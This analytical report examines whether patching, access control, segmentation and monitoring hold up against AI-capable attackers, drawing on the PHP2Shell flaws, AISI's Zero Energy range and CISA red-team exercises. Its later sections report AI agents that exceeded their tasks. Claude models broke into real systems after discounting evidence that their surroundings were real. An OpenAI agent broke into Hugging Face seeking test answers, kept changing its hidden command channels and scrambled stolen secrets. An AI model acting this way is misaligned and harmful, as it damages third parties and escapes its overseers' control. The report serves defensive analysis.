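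Maintainers cannot avoid this by withholding a fix, because everyone would stay vulnerable to anyone else who found the flaw. But they can share the fix privately with the largest users before publishing it. The PHP maintainers did this, and it worked until two days before the planned release.

### The leak and the attacks

The release was due on Thursday 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began circulating online. An anonymous post on the forum Hacker News described the problem, and screenshots of it reached other social networks before the post came down. A picture of Calif's attack tool leaked as well. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and PHP brought the release forward to 21 October.

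For about a day, site owners knew the danger was serious but had no patch, and much of the advice they received was wrong. The most common suggestion was to switch off a setting that affected only the second flaw, so someone who did only that could have felt safe while still exposed to the memory-limit flaw. PHP's own first recommendation for that flaw was to remove the memory limit temporarily, but Daubois writes that none of the write-ups he had read mentioned it.

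Some organisations restricted access instead. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (PHP Architect, 2026) mentions that governments across Europe also took servers offline.

Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted PHP2Shell attack on 17 October, four days before the patches were released. Amazon does not know how the attacker got the details of the flaw, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the end of the day.

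Very few of these attempts succeeded. By 22 October the security company Defiant had blocked more than 74,000 probes and attacks, with no confirmed break-ins among the more than 5 million WordPress sites it protects. Germany's cyber agency said the flaws were harder to exploit than it had expected. On 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described the first well-documented successes, which were 35 attacks on decoys that a researcher had set up to be easy targets. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on its sensors by 28 October, of which two succeeded.

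That same day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network connected to the US government. This would be much more serious than a break-in on a decoy, but early attributions in this case were unreliable. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks had just withdrawn a statement tying PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

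Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The limited damage is weak evidence that it did, because the damage was limited partly by the response. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, gives credit to the fixes that the largest hosting companies received privately, which covered a large share of the internet before attackers had the details. He also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. The security firm Trail of Bits built an exploit but kept it private. Its chief executive says the exploit works against ordinary configurations under load and gives full control of the machine. If it had leaked along with the screenshots, the damage might have been much worse.

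Installing the October release was not enough to secure PHP either. Two days after its release, someone disclosed another PHP flaw, and the fix was still pending on 19 November when *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) was written. PHP fixed seven critical flaws later that day. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

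### Time to exploit and the number of flaws

In May 2025 the NCSC put the time to exploit at days. A year later the Cloud Security Alliance put it at hours, citing the Zero Day Clock, a tracker by the security researcher Sergej Epp. In its June model, the Alliance still assumed one to seven days for a critical flaw.

Such figures depend on what counts as the first use. For PHP2Shell, the time to exploit was minus four days if Amazon's first recorded attempt counts. One research team said it had built a working exploit in less than a day. GreyNoise did not see an attack succeed on its sensors until more than six days after the patch. Only a successful attack matters to a victim, but nobody knows on the day of a release whether a working exploit will take an hour or a week. Amazon argues that attackers now move too quickly for the usual patching deadlines of 7 or 30 days, and that companies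 should set deadlines in hours.

The number of flaws is rising too, though they are hard to count. The main PHP2Shell flaw is number 109,618 in the CVE catalogue for 2026. This overstates the total, because organisations reserve numbers in blocks and leave some unused. Even so, it points to strong growth since 2024, when the catalogue gained about 40,000 entries in the whole year. The catalogue also leaves out many flaws that developers find in their own products. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and according to the Cloud Security Alliance, only three of them warranted a catalogue entry.

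Mozilla's search came in the early months of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access for defenders. By May 2026, about 40 software makers and open-source projects had joined the programme, and Mythos Preview had found thousands of critical flaws across every major operating system and browser. The Alliance's main reservation is that any such group covers only a small part of the world's software. Even the group's members have trouble keeping up with repairs.

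The NCSC traces its expected wave of patches to technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. PHP's maintainers, for example, had known about its memory-limit problem for two years, but it became urgent only when AI helped show how to exploit it.

Suppose the furniture maker's staff can test and install ten patches a week, but fifteen arrive each week. After six months, 130 patches are waiting. If the rate then drops to five a week, clearing the backlog takes another six months. A company can therefore manage a short wave of patches if it installs the most urgent ones first. If the higher rate is permanent, the company has to hire more staff, automate the work or run less software.

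### How many systems remain exposed

The effect of faster patching is easy to estimate. Suppose a company has 200 servers with the same flaw, a working exploit appears 9 hours after the patch, and the company patches its servers at a steady rate over T hours. The share still exposed t hours after the release is

exposed share = 1 − t/T

If patching takes 14 days, about 97 per cent of the servers are still exposed when the exploit appears, compared with 62.5 per cent if it takes 24 hours.

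Those percentages understate the benefit of speed, because they don't measure how long each server stays exposed afterwards. The slow company has about 195 exposed servers at hour nine and needs another 327 hours to finish. Since the number falls steadily to zero, its total exposure from then on is half of 195 times 327, or roughly 32,000 server-hours. The fast company has 125 exposed servers and needs another 15 hours, for a total of about 940 server-hours, so patching 14 times as fast cuts the exposure by a factor of 34.

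But an attacker who can try every address needs only one exposed server, and the fast company still has 125 when the exploit appears. Taking servers off the internet can help more than patching faster. Suppose only 20 of the slow company's 200 servers face the internet, and it patches those first. At its usual rate, 15 of the 20 are still exposed when the exploit appears at hour nine. If it had already taken those 15 off the internet, it would need to patch only the other five, and at the same rate it would finish in about 8 hours and 24 minutes, before the exploit appeared. The remaining 195 servers would still be vulnerable to an intruder who got in some other way, but an outsider could not attack them directly.

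None of this helps against a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. If attackers have a working exploit four days before the patch comes out, every internet-facing server is exposed for those four days, even if the company installs the patch immediately. A server that was already off the internet remains out of reach.

### Whether AI will run out of flaws to find

Some people in the industry hope this problem is temporary, because defenders with good enough AI could eventually find every flaw in a program that never changes. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a talk by two of Google's security chiefs on the company's effort to reach zero vulnerabilities within two years.

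Most programs change, however. Suppose developers add 10 serious flaws to a large product every month and repair a tenth of those present. The number of flaws settles at 100, where monthly repairs equal additions. If AI helps developers repair half of the flaws each month, the number settles at 20. If AI also helps them write more code, so that they add 30 flaws a month, it settles at 60. Finding and repairing a larger share of flaws can therefore greatly reduce their number, but cannot bring it to zero while developers keep adding new ones.

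Developers can also search code for flaws before they release it, which cuts the number of new ones. The Alliance expects AI to reduce defects in new software, though it notes that organisations are shipping more code. AI-driven searches are leading some Linux developers to delete little-used code from the kernel, which removes flaws that nobody has found. Rewriting old programs in languages that rule out memory errors would remove whole classes of flaws.

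PHP's record so far is inconclusive. Its maintainers had an outside audit in 2024, a scan with Claude Mythos earlier this year and further audits in the summer and autumn, and they still had seven critical flaws to repair in November. That could mean that PHP has a very large number of flaws, or that the searches are finally working through them. Several more rounds of searching with better models would help to tell which.

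For software that nobody maintains, discovery mainly helps attackers. PHP2Shell affects versions of PHP back to 5.4, released in 2012. Daubois had not seen an exploit demonstrated on the oldest versions, but their code contains the same sudden jump. The official releases fix only versions 8.2 to 8.5, although OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists source-code fixes for three older ones. Arghire (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions. In the exposure calculation, a system without a patch stays at 100 per cent for as long as it is connected.

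Many owners do not know they have such software. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria says PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office appliances. He considers these devices low-risk if they are not exposed to untrusted networks, so an owner who cannot patch one can still disconnect it from the internet or replace it.

Other equipment has patches but can rarely be shut down to install them. If the furniture maker shuts down its saws for maintenance one week a year, it takes six months on average to install a patch for their control software. Open-weight models take about as long to catch up with the best closed models on cyber tasks. By the time the saws are patched, anybody may be able to run a model as good as the one that found the flaw. The owner of machines like these therefore has to rely mainly on keeping intruders away from them rather than on patching.

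### When updates install themselves

Few companies can patch thousands of machines by hand within hours. Automatic updates make that speed possible, but they spread a bad update just as fast. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and disrupted airlines and hospitals. It withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

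A malicious update can be worse, because nothing appears to go wrong. In 2020 a Russian intelligence service hid code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, so keeping their software current gave the spies a way in. Attackers with capable AI may find it easier to break into a software maker and do the same.

Still, it is probably better to patch internet-facing systems quickly. Suppose automatic patching carries a 10 per cent chance each year of a faulty update that costs a company £50,000 in lost work, while waiting two weeks to install each patch adds a 2 per cent chance each year of a break-in that costs £1 million. The expected cost is £5,000 a year for automatic patching and £20,000 for waiting. For a machine deep inside the network, the added break-in risk might be a tenth as large. Waiting would then have an expected cost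 of only £2,000 a year and would be the better choice.

A company can also update a few machines first, check that they still work and then update the rest, which adds perhaps an hour. This would have caught the CrowdStrike fault, which crashed machines almost at once, but not the SolarWinds code, which lay dormant for up to two weeks. Restricting what the updated program can access helps more against that kind of attack.

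### Verdict: patching carries over only if changed

Patching will remain necessary against much more capable attackers, because a known flaw on a reachable system is one of the easiest ways in, and AI makes it easier still to exploit. But patching monthly or fortnightly will lose much of its value. For patching to remain effective, a company needs to patch internet-facing systems automatically and within hours, have few such systems, and disconnect or replace any that no longer receive patches. Faster patching cannot shorten the time before a patch exists, so the company also needs other controls for that period.

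A more favourable verdict would be reasonable if repeated searches of widely used programs, each with a better model, found fewer serious flaws each time and the number of new flaws stayed low. The verdict should become less favourable if most serious break-ins came to rely on flaws that had no patch, or if reliable exploits regularly appeared within minutes of a release. In the PHP2Shell case, attackers made attempts before the patch came out, but the documented successful attacks came days after it.

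## Access control and network separation against an attacker that finds its own routes

Until a patch exists and staff have installed it, a company depends on passkeys and multi-factor login to limit who can log in, least privilege to limit what each account can do, and segmentation to limit which machines can connect to each other. An intruder can often combine several harmless-looking permissions into a route to something valuable. People used to miss most of these combinations, but an AI agent can try them systematically.

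### What a passkey stops

Multi-factor authentication protects an account whose password has leaked, but an attacker can often get past the second factor too. If an employee types a password and a six-digit code into a fake login page, the attacker's software can enter both on the real page before the code expires. If the second factor is a prompt on the employee's phone, an attacker who has the password can keep sending prompts until the employee accepts one to make them stop.

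With a passkey, the employee has no secret to type. The phone or computer creates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays on the device, or in a password manager that copies it between the owner's devices, and the website holds the public key. At login, the passkey signs a challenge tied to the website's address, as a physical security key does, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. A fake page therefore gets nothing it can use, and thieves who steal the website's public keys cannot log in with them.

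Passkeys should therefore hold up well as AI improves. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC's December advice is to use passkeys wherever possible and another form of multi-factor authentication elsewhere, particularly for remote access and administrators.

A passkey protects only the login. After a login, the website gives the browser a session token, a long random value that the browser sends with every request so that the employee doesn't have to log in again for each page. The website treats anyone who has the token as the employee. Malicious software on a laptop can copy the token, and the attacker can then use the account from another computer without the passkey.

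A company can shorten sessions, or ask for the passkey again before a sensitive action such as changing a supplier's bank details. It can also tie the session token to the device, so each session needs regular proof from a key that never leaves the laptop. A copied token then soon stops working on other devices. However, an intruder who controls the laptop can still act through it while the employee is logged in.

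Attackers can also avoid the passkey if the account has a weaker way in. Suppose the furniture maker's help desk sets up a new passkey for anyone who phones and gives a staff number. An attacker with a convincing artificial voice can ask for one. Programs are another gap. A backup program that runs at two in the morning has nobody to approve its login, so it usually relies on a stored password or key. Staff easily forget about these credentials, which an AI agent can find without much difficulty.

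### A small network as a graph

Security teams draw the network as a graph to see what an intruder could reach with a stolen credential. Each point is a machine, and an arrow from one machine to another means that an intruder who controls the first could take over the second. To do so, the intruder needs an open connection between the two and a way into the second, such as a permission, a stored password or an exploitable flaw.

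Segmentation removes connections by placing a firewall between two parts of the network, which refuses any connection not on a list of permitted ones. Least privilege removes permissions, so that an account that can reach a machine still cannot log in to it. Either measure is enough to close a route between two machines, unless the target machine has a flaw that lets an intruder in without logging in.

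Here is part of the furniture maker's network. The intruder starts on an office laptop and wants to reach the computer that controls the saws.

```
                ┌──> mail server ────────┐
                │                        v
office laptop ──┼─────────────────> file server ──> management server ──> saw controller
                │                        ^
                └──> print server ───────┘
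```

The intruder can reach the file server directly, through the mail server, or through the print server. All three routes then go from the file server to the management server. That step is possible because an installer once allowed the file server's backup account to log in to the management server, a permission nobody has needed since. If the company removes it, all three routes disappear, and staff can still use their mail, files and printers.

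The same reasoning works for networks too large to check by eye. The smallest number of arrows a company has to remove to block every route equals the largest number of routes that share no arrow. Here that number is one, because every route uses the arrow between the file server and the management server. Software can find such arrows among thousands of machines.

Now suppose that two years ago a technician saved the management server's password in a script on the print server. This adds an arrow from the print server to the management server, so the intruder can reach the saws again. Someone would have to read the script to notice the problem. A permissions review would miss it because the password belongs to an administrator who is supposed to have access.

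A firewall that refused connections from the print server to the management server would make the password useless on that route. This protection matters more in a larger network. If 180 office machines can all connect to 20 protected ones, there are 3,600 possible connections. Even if the chance that an office machine holds a credential for a given protected machine is only 1 in 10,000, independently for each pair, the chance that at least one route exists is about 30 per cent. If the firewall permits only one of those connections, the chance falls to 0.01 per cent.

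This calculation assumes that the firewall works and that the permitted connection is safe. If office computers can send orders to a server in the workshop, an intruder can use a flaw in the program that receives the orders. The firewall would let the attack through because the connection is permitted.

### A route through AISI's own systems

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found a route of this kind in its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff tested a copy of the platform that held no real data. They assumed an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and asked AI models to reach information the researcher should not be able to read.

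One model combined five independent steps into a route to other users' data and running programs that required no action from those users. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model's usage cost less than £150, and tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI has since closed the route.

Asking a model to read the source code took the least preparation but the most time from experienced engineers, who had to sort through many exaggerated reports. The staff found the five-step route by letting a model act inside the copy, both on its own and with a security researcher approving each action. AISI has specialist engineers, but the furniture maker would probably need to hire someone to run such an exercise and judge the results.

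### When the attacker can break the limit itself

Least privilege works only if the system that enforces it is secure. An intruder who can exploit a flaw in a computer's operating system can ignore an account's limits, as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's Linux tests. iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root* describes an exercise in which OpenAI's agents built 948 distinct exploits that give an ordinary Linux account full control of a machine. A capable attacker on an unpatched machine may need only one of them to work.

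An intruder with full control of a print server does not automatically gain control of other machines. If a firewall on separate hardware blocks the route to the management server, controlling the print server does not change the firewall's rules. A company should therefore not rely on account limits alone to separate important data from untrusted users on the same machine.

An attacker may also do serious damage without exceeding an account's permissions. LaPorte (2026), in *Your Cloud Permissions Worked Exactly as Designed. That Was the Problem*, discusses an attack by the group Storm-3168 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. LaPorte argues that least privilege can limit what a stolen identity reaches, but that companies also need independent safeguards. For example, the furniture maker's backup program may need permission to delete old backups. An intruder who steals its credentials could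 use that permission to delete every backup, unless the system requires a second person's approval or blocks the deletion of recent copies.

### Zero Energy: a network with no planted way in

In November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models against Zero Energy, a network that combined many of these controls. AISI's earlier test networks contained a weakness for the models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy has stronger controls and no deliberately planted route.

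The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. SpecterOps maintains BloodHound, a widely used program that graphs attack routes through real networks. The designers listed likely threats, and experts reviewed the design. They presumably knew of no route to the target, since AISI would otherwise have closed it.

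The network uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to which Windows machines. The corporate, management and research parts of the company each have a separate forest, a group of accounts and machines with its own administrators. An administrator in one forest does not automatically have power in another. The range also has single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the machines.

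Each model started on a computer with ordinary hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login. AISI told it only to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's built-in administrator account. Windows accepts this kind of hash instead of the password for some logins, so an attacker who has it can take control of the research machines.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
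|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of this model from 10 to 13 November. He quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

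Twelve successes in twelve runs show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's success rate under these conditions is at least about 78 per cent, though not that it always succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Some news reports contrasted the five hours of the fastest run with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the time taken to build a test doesn't show how human attackers would have done on it. AISI published no human time for the range that would allow a direct comparison.

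How the models succeeded matters more for access control than how long they took. AISI describes their work as "original and experimental security research". The models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. A program that graphs known permissions and weaknesses would not show a route that depends on a technique nobody has used before.

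### What the test leaves open

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services and login servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

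AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in a simulated network. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps some login secrets in a part of the machine that the rest of Windows cannot read. Finally, the machines lacked the latest patches because AISI had built them from a set that predated September.

Other conditions made the task harder, or at least different. The models had no employees to trick and no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools. The network was small and new, without the old accounts and half-finished projects that give intruders a way into many real companies. It also had no cloud systems, which most companies use for logins, storage or security, so the test gives little evidence about routes through them.

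AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better attack software, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. The NCSC cautions against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It also expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027.

In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test models that start outside the network separately from models that already have a foothold inside it. This should show how much of the models' success came from the router mistake. A fair test of the best available defences would also need current patches and the Windows protections that AISI had turned off.

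### Whether access control failed or was incomplete

The result could mean either that access control stops working once an attacker can do original research, or that the models succeeded because the controls had gaps that a company could close.

The router mistake supports the second explanation, at least for segmentation. The range's design put protected services behind outward-facing machines, but the mistake let the models bypass those machines from the start, so their success is weak evidence against the boundary as AISI designed it. The missing patches may also have helped, but nobody outside AISI can say how much without knowing which flaws the models used.

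The fact that Credential Guard was turned off is a less convincing excuse. The models were trying to obtain a login secret, so turning it off may well have made their work easier. But Credential Guard does not protect the database that holds all of a domain's accounts, among other places where Windows keeps such secrets. A model that could reach that database might have succeeded even with Credential Guard on.

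The models' own research supports the more pessimistic explanation. The models started without a login, and the two newer ones obtained the most powerful login in the research domain in all of their completed runs. If a model can find a new flaw in a service that the company has to leave reachable, removing unnecessary permissions does not close that route. The company can only reduce the number of reachable services and limit what an intruder gains by taking one over.

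On balance, the evidence points more to incomplete controls than to a general failure of access control. However, AISI had five months, specialist help and a new network, and it still left an important connection open by mistake. Most companies have less expertise and a much messier network. Completing the controls is possible in principle, but the test suggests that even experts cannot assume they have done it.

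### When an isolated network is not isolated

Isolation is the strictest form of segmentation. An isolated network has no connection to the outside, so it should protect even against an attacker who can find new flaws in any service. AI developers rely on isolation when they test how well models can carry out attacks, but in the summer of 2026 several of them found that it had failed. The best known of these incidents was the break-in at Hugging Face.

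Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Without the internet connection, the same behaviour would have harmed nobody outside the test.

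The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, but with a different cause. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. It ran one security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took action against real people or organisations that went beyond its task. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

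So AISI had never isolated these agents. It relied on them to stay within their task, and most did. This is like the furniture maker giving a contractor a key to the whole building and telling them to enter only one room. The contractor may comply most of the time, but can still enter the other rooms.

A few uneventful runs are also poor evidence of safety. If each run had the same independent 10-in-122 chance of trouble, a team watching only ten runs would have about a 43 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Testing the connection directly is much quicker, because if a machine that should be isolated can reach a website, the isolation has failed, whatever the agents on it have done so far.

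The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments. The NCSC supported the work, and AISI then resumed most of its testing.

Zero Energy came about six weeks later. AISI kept the internet switched off throughout, so the new restriction on outside access appears to have worked. But the router inside the range allowed connections its designers had not intended. Although that mistake affected only a simulated company, it shows that an organisation can get one boundary right and another wrong in the same test.

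Ordinary companies can make the same mistake more easily. The furniture maker may believe that its saws have no internet connection because its network diagram shows none. But the saws' manufacturer may have fitted each one with a mobile modem for remote support. An attacker who breaks into the manufacturer's support system could reach the saws without passing through the furniture maker's network.

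Even a correct boundary can fail later. Suppose a company changes its firewall rules once a week, and each change has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally opening a forbidden connection. Over a year, the chance of at least one accident is about 41 per cent. The connection will stay open for about six months on average if the company tests the boundary once a year, and about half a day if it tests every night.

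The test has to run from a machine inside the isolated area and cover every kind of connection, including wireless and mobile. It should not rely on the firewall's rule list, because a mistake in the list would then affect both the firewall and the test. For equipment such as the saws, someone also has to open the cabinet and look.

### Verdict: access control and separation carry over only if changed

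Passkeys and blocked connections should keep most of their value against much more capable attackers, but only on the routes they cover. A company needs passkeys for every administrator and every remote login, and equally strong checks for account recovery. It should remove stored credentials it does not need and restrict where the others work. The most important limits should hold even if an intruder controls the machine they are likely to take over first. The company should use AI to look for remaining routes after every major change, and test its boundaries every night. Annual permission reviews and network diagrams will lose much of their value.

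AISI could nearly settle the question by repeating the Zero Energy test with the router repaired, the missing Windows protections turned on and current patches installed. If the best models still reached the research domain from an ordinary foothold in most runs, separation inside a company's network should be rated "loses value". If they failed even with several times as many tokens, and newer models kept failing too, these controls would carry over without much change.

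AISI would need more than a dozen runs to show that the controls held. After twelve failed attacks in a row, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the attacker's success rate was below about 22 per cent. At $168 a run, an attacker with a 22 per cent success rate would pay an average of about $760 for each network it compromised. Showing that the rate was below 1 per cent would take about 300 consecutive failed attacks and cost AISI roughly $50,000.

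## Whether monitoring, response and recovery remain fast enough

Since even experts leave connections open by mistake, a company has to plan for intruders who get in. It needs to notice them, stop them before they do serious damage, and rebuild whatever they do damage. AI makes intruders faster, which leaves the company less time to notice and stop them. Rebuilding depends much less on the attacker's speed because it starts after the attack is over.

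### Signatures, unusual behaviour and decoys

A signature is a pattern that an earlier attack left behind, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the name a hacking tool sends when it connects to a server. Software that searches for signatures raises few false alarms, but it finds only what somebody has already seen and recorded. A small change to a tool often hides it. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that, in an exercise published in August 2026, testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) altered BloodHound, the program that graphs attack routes, to get it past protective software. An AI agent could make a new change for every target, so signatures will probably catch mostly careless attackers.

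Other software looks for unusual behaviour, such as an accounts clerk's laptop suddenly requesting a list of every administrator. This method can detect attacks that have not been seen before, but it needs a good record of normal activity, and most unusual events are innocent.

Suppose the furniture maker's systems record a million events a day, of which ten belong to an intruder. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the intruder's events and wrongly flags one innocent event in a thousand raises about 1,010 alarms a day. About 10 of them are real, and at five minutes each, checking them all would take 84 hours of work. If the company can tune the detector to flag one innocent event in 100,000, it gets about 20 alarms a day, half of them real, and one person can check them in about 100 minutes.

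A decoy is a server, file or password that staff have no reason to use. Almost any use of it therefore deserves attention, even if defenders don't know the attack. Amazon's decoys recorded an attempted PHP2Shell attack four days before a patch existed.

Decoys also make an AI agent easier to detect if it searches a network thoroughly. If 10 of the 200 machines on a network are decoys, an intruder who tries 20 machines at random has about a 66 per cent chance of touching at least one, while an agent that tries all 200 is certain to. However, an intruder with a stolen password for the right server may not need to try any others, and a capable one may recognise a decoy. AISI's ranges do not test whether intruders can recognise decoys.

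### Between the alarm and the disconnected machine

To stop an intruder, software or a person has to notice the intrusion, someone has to decide that the alarm is real and worth an interruption, and someone has to act on that decision. The response time is the sum of these delays. Suppose the furniture maker's software takes a minute to notice an intruder and disconnecting the machine takes another, but the alarm goes off at 2 a.m. on Saturday and nobody reads it until 8 a.m. on Monday. The response takes about 54 hours, and a detector twice as fast would shorten it by only 30 seconds.

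Organisations tested by CISA have failed at different points along this chain. A large organisation with sites across the United States noticed nothing, even when the testers tried to set off a response (CISA, 2023). In CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the organisation tested found evidence of the first intrusion but did not act on it promptly, and the testers went on to take over its Windows domain.

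### The same attack on two organisations

For its August 2026 advisory, AA26-237A, CISA attacked two organisations that had volunteered, using similar methods on both at the same time. Organisation A provides government services, and Organisation B runs water and wastewater systems.

At Organisation A, the testers found a web application that still had its default passwords. They used it to send phishing messages from an internal address, which got them onto four workstations. They then exploited a badly configured certificate service to request certificates in an administrator's name, and used those to take over the domain.

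Organisation A's software detected some of this. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the security staff received low- and medium-severity alerts but did not respond to them. Thousands of false alarms from ordinary business activity, some with higher ratings, hid the real ones. The organisation's several security teams used different products and could not see each other's alerts. When staff investigated one real alert, they could not find out who owned the server or what it was for, so they recorded a false alarm. They also had no written procedure for escalating doubtful cases, and Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, writes that they usually responded to doubt by waiting.

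The testers knew all this because they were reading the security team's email and recording what its members typed. An intruder with that access learns of a planned response before it starts. A company therefore needs a way to discuss an incident outside its own network, which can be as simple as calling private phone numbers from a list kept on paper.

At Organisation B, three employees clicked on a malicious link. The monitoring software raised a medium-severity alert because a program had loaded a component it did not normally use. Staff checked the alerts and disconnected the three workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, which cut the testers off. Staff then wiped and reinstalled the machines before returning them to their users.

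To continue the exercise, CISA asked its contacts at Organisation B to run the testers' program on an ordinary machine. From there the testers found a configuration file containing the password to an account with power over a domain controller, a server that checks logins. They used the account to copy the domain's secrets. They also gained access to every employee's mailbox in the cloud. Organisation B's software detected one of the cloud tools by its name and flagged an unusual number of requests, but the testers already had access by then. The defenders caught the testers again at a gateway to the industrial network, and The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the testers never entered the industrial systems.

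Both organisations lost control of their Windows domain, but Organisation B lost it only after giving back the access that its staff had just taken away. Its quick response to the original break-in worked, but it did much less well once the testers were inside with a valid password, the stage where a more capable attacker would spend most of its time. The testers were also human, and an AI agent might have left the slowest of the three workstations for another machine well before the twentieth minute.

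Neither organisation had a procedure for cancelling stolen session tokens. Disconnecting a laptop does not end a cloud session that an intruder has already copied to another computer, so the intruder may still have access.

### An AI attacker in a monitored network

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of how alarms perform against AI attackers than CISA's exercises or AISI's ranges, because the attackers spent days in a real company's network with monitoring switched on. They were OpenAI models looking for the answers to a test.

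*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is Hugging Face's technical account of the attack. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent uploaded a dataset whose settings made one of Hugging Face's processing machines reveal its passwords and later run the agent's code. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the agent went from access to that machine to administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, an average of more than five a minute.

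Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise, and that connecting several signals revealed an AI agent's break-in. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* says the system did not raise the alert's severity or page the staff on call. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says instead that nothing connected the signals while the attack was running. In both accounts, the software detected signs of the attack, but nobody was told in time to decide what to do. The agent was inside the network for about two and a half days before the security team cut its access on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

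Stopping the agent piece by piece would have been difficult. It received commands through more than a hundred single-use addresses on public services, so blocking one would have achieved little. Its programs ran on eleven machines and restarted each other if one was deleted. OpenAI had already seen how quickly its agents adapted. On 4 July, after the agents overloaded an internal server, the company cancelled the credentials they had taken, deleted the messages they were leaving for each other and patched the flaw. Willison dates the agents' next message channel to 8 July.

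Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed. Each failure gives defenders another chance to notice an intruder, but it also adds to what Hugging Face called "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". A person who spent one minute on each action would need more than seven working weeks to review them all. Hugging Face gave the job to AI agents, which worked through the records in hours. The review mattered for stopping the attacker as well as for reconstructing what happened, because a company can cancel only the credentials it knows were stolen. The agent had scrambled much of what it took, so a plain text search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that turned up after decoding.

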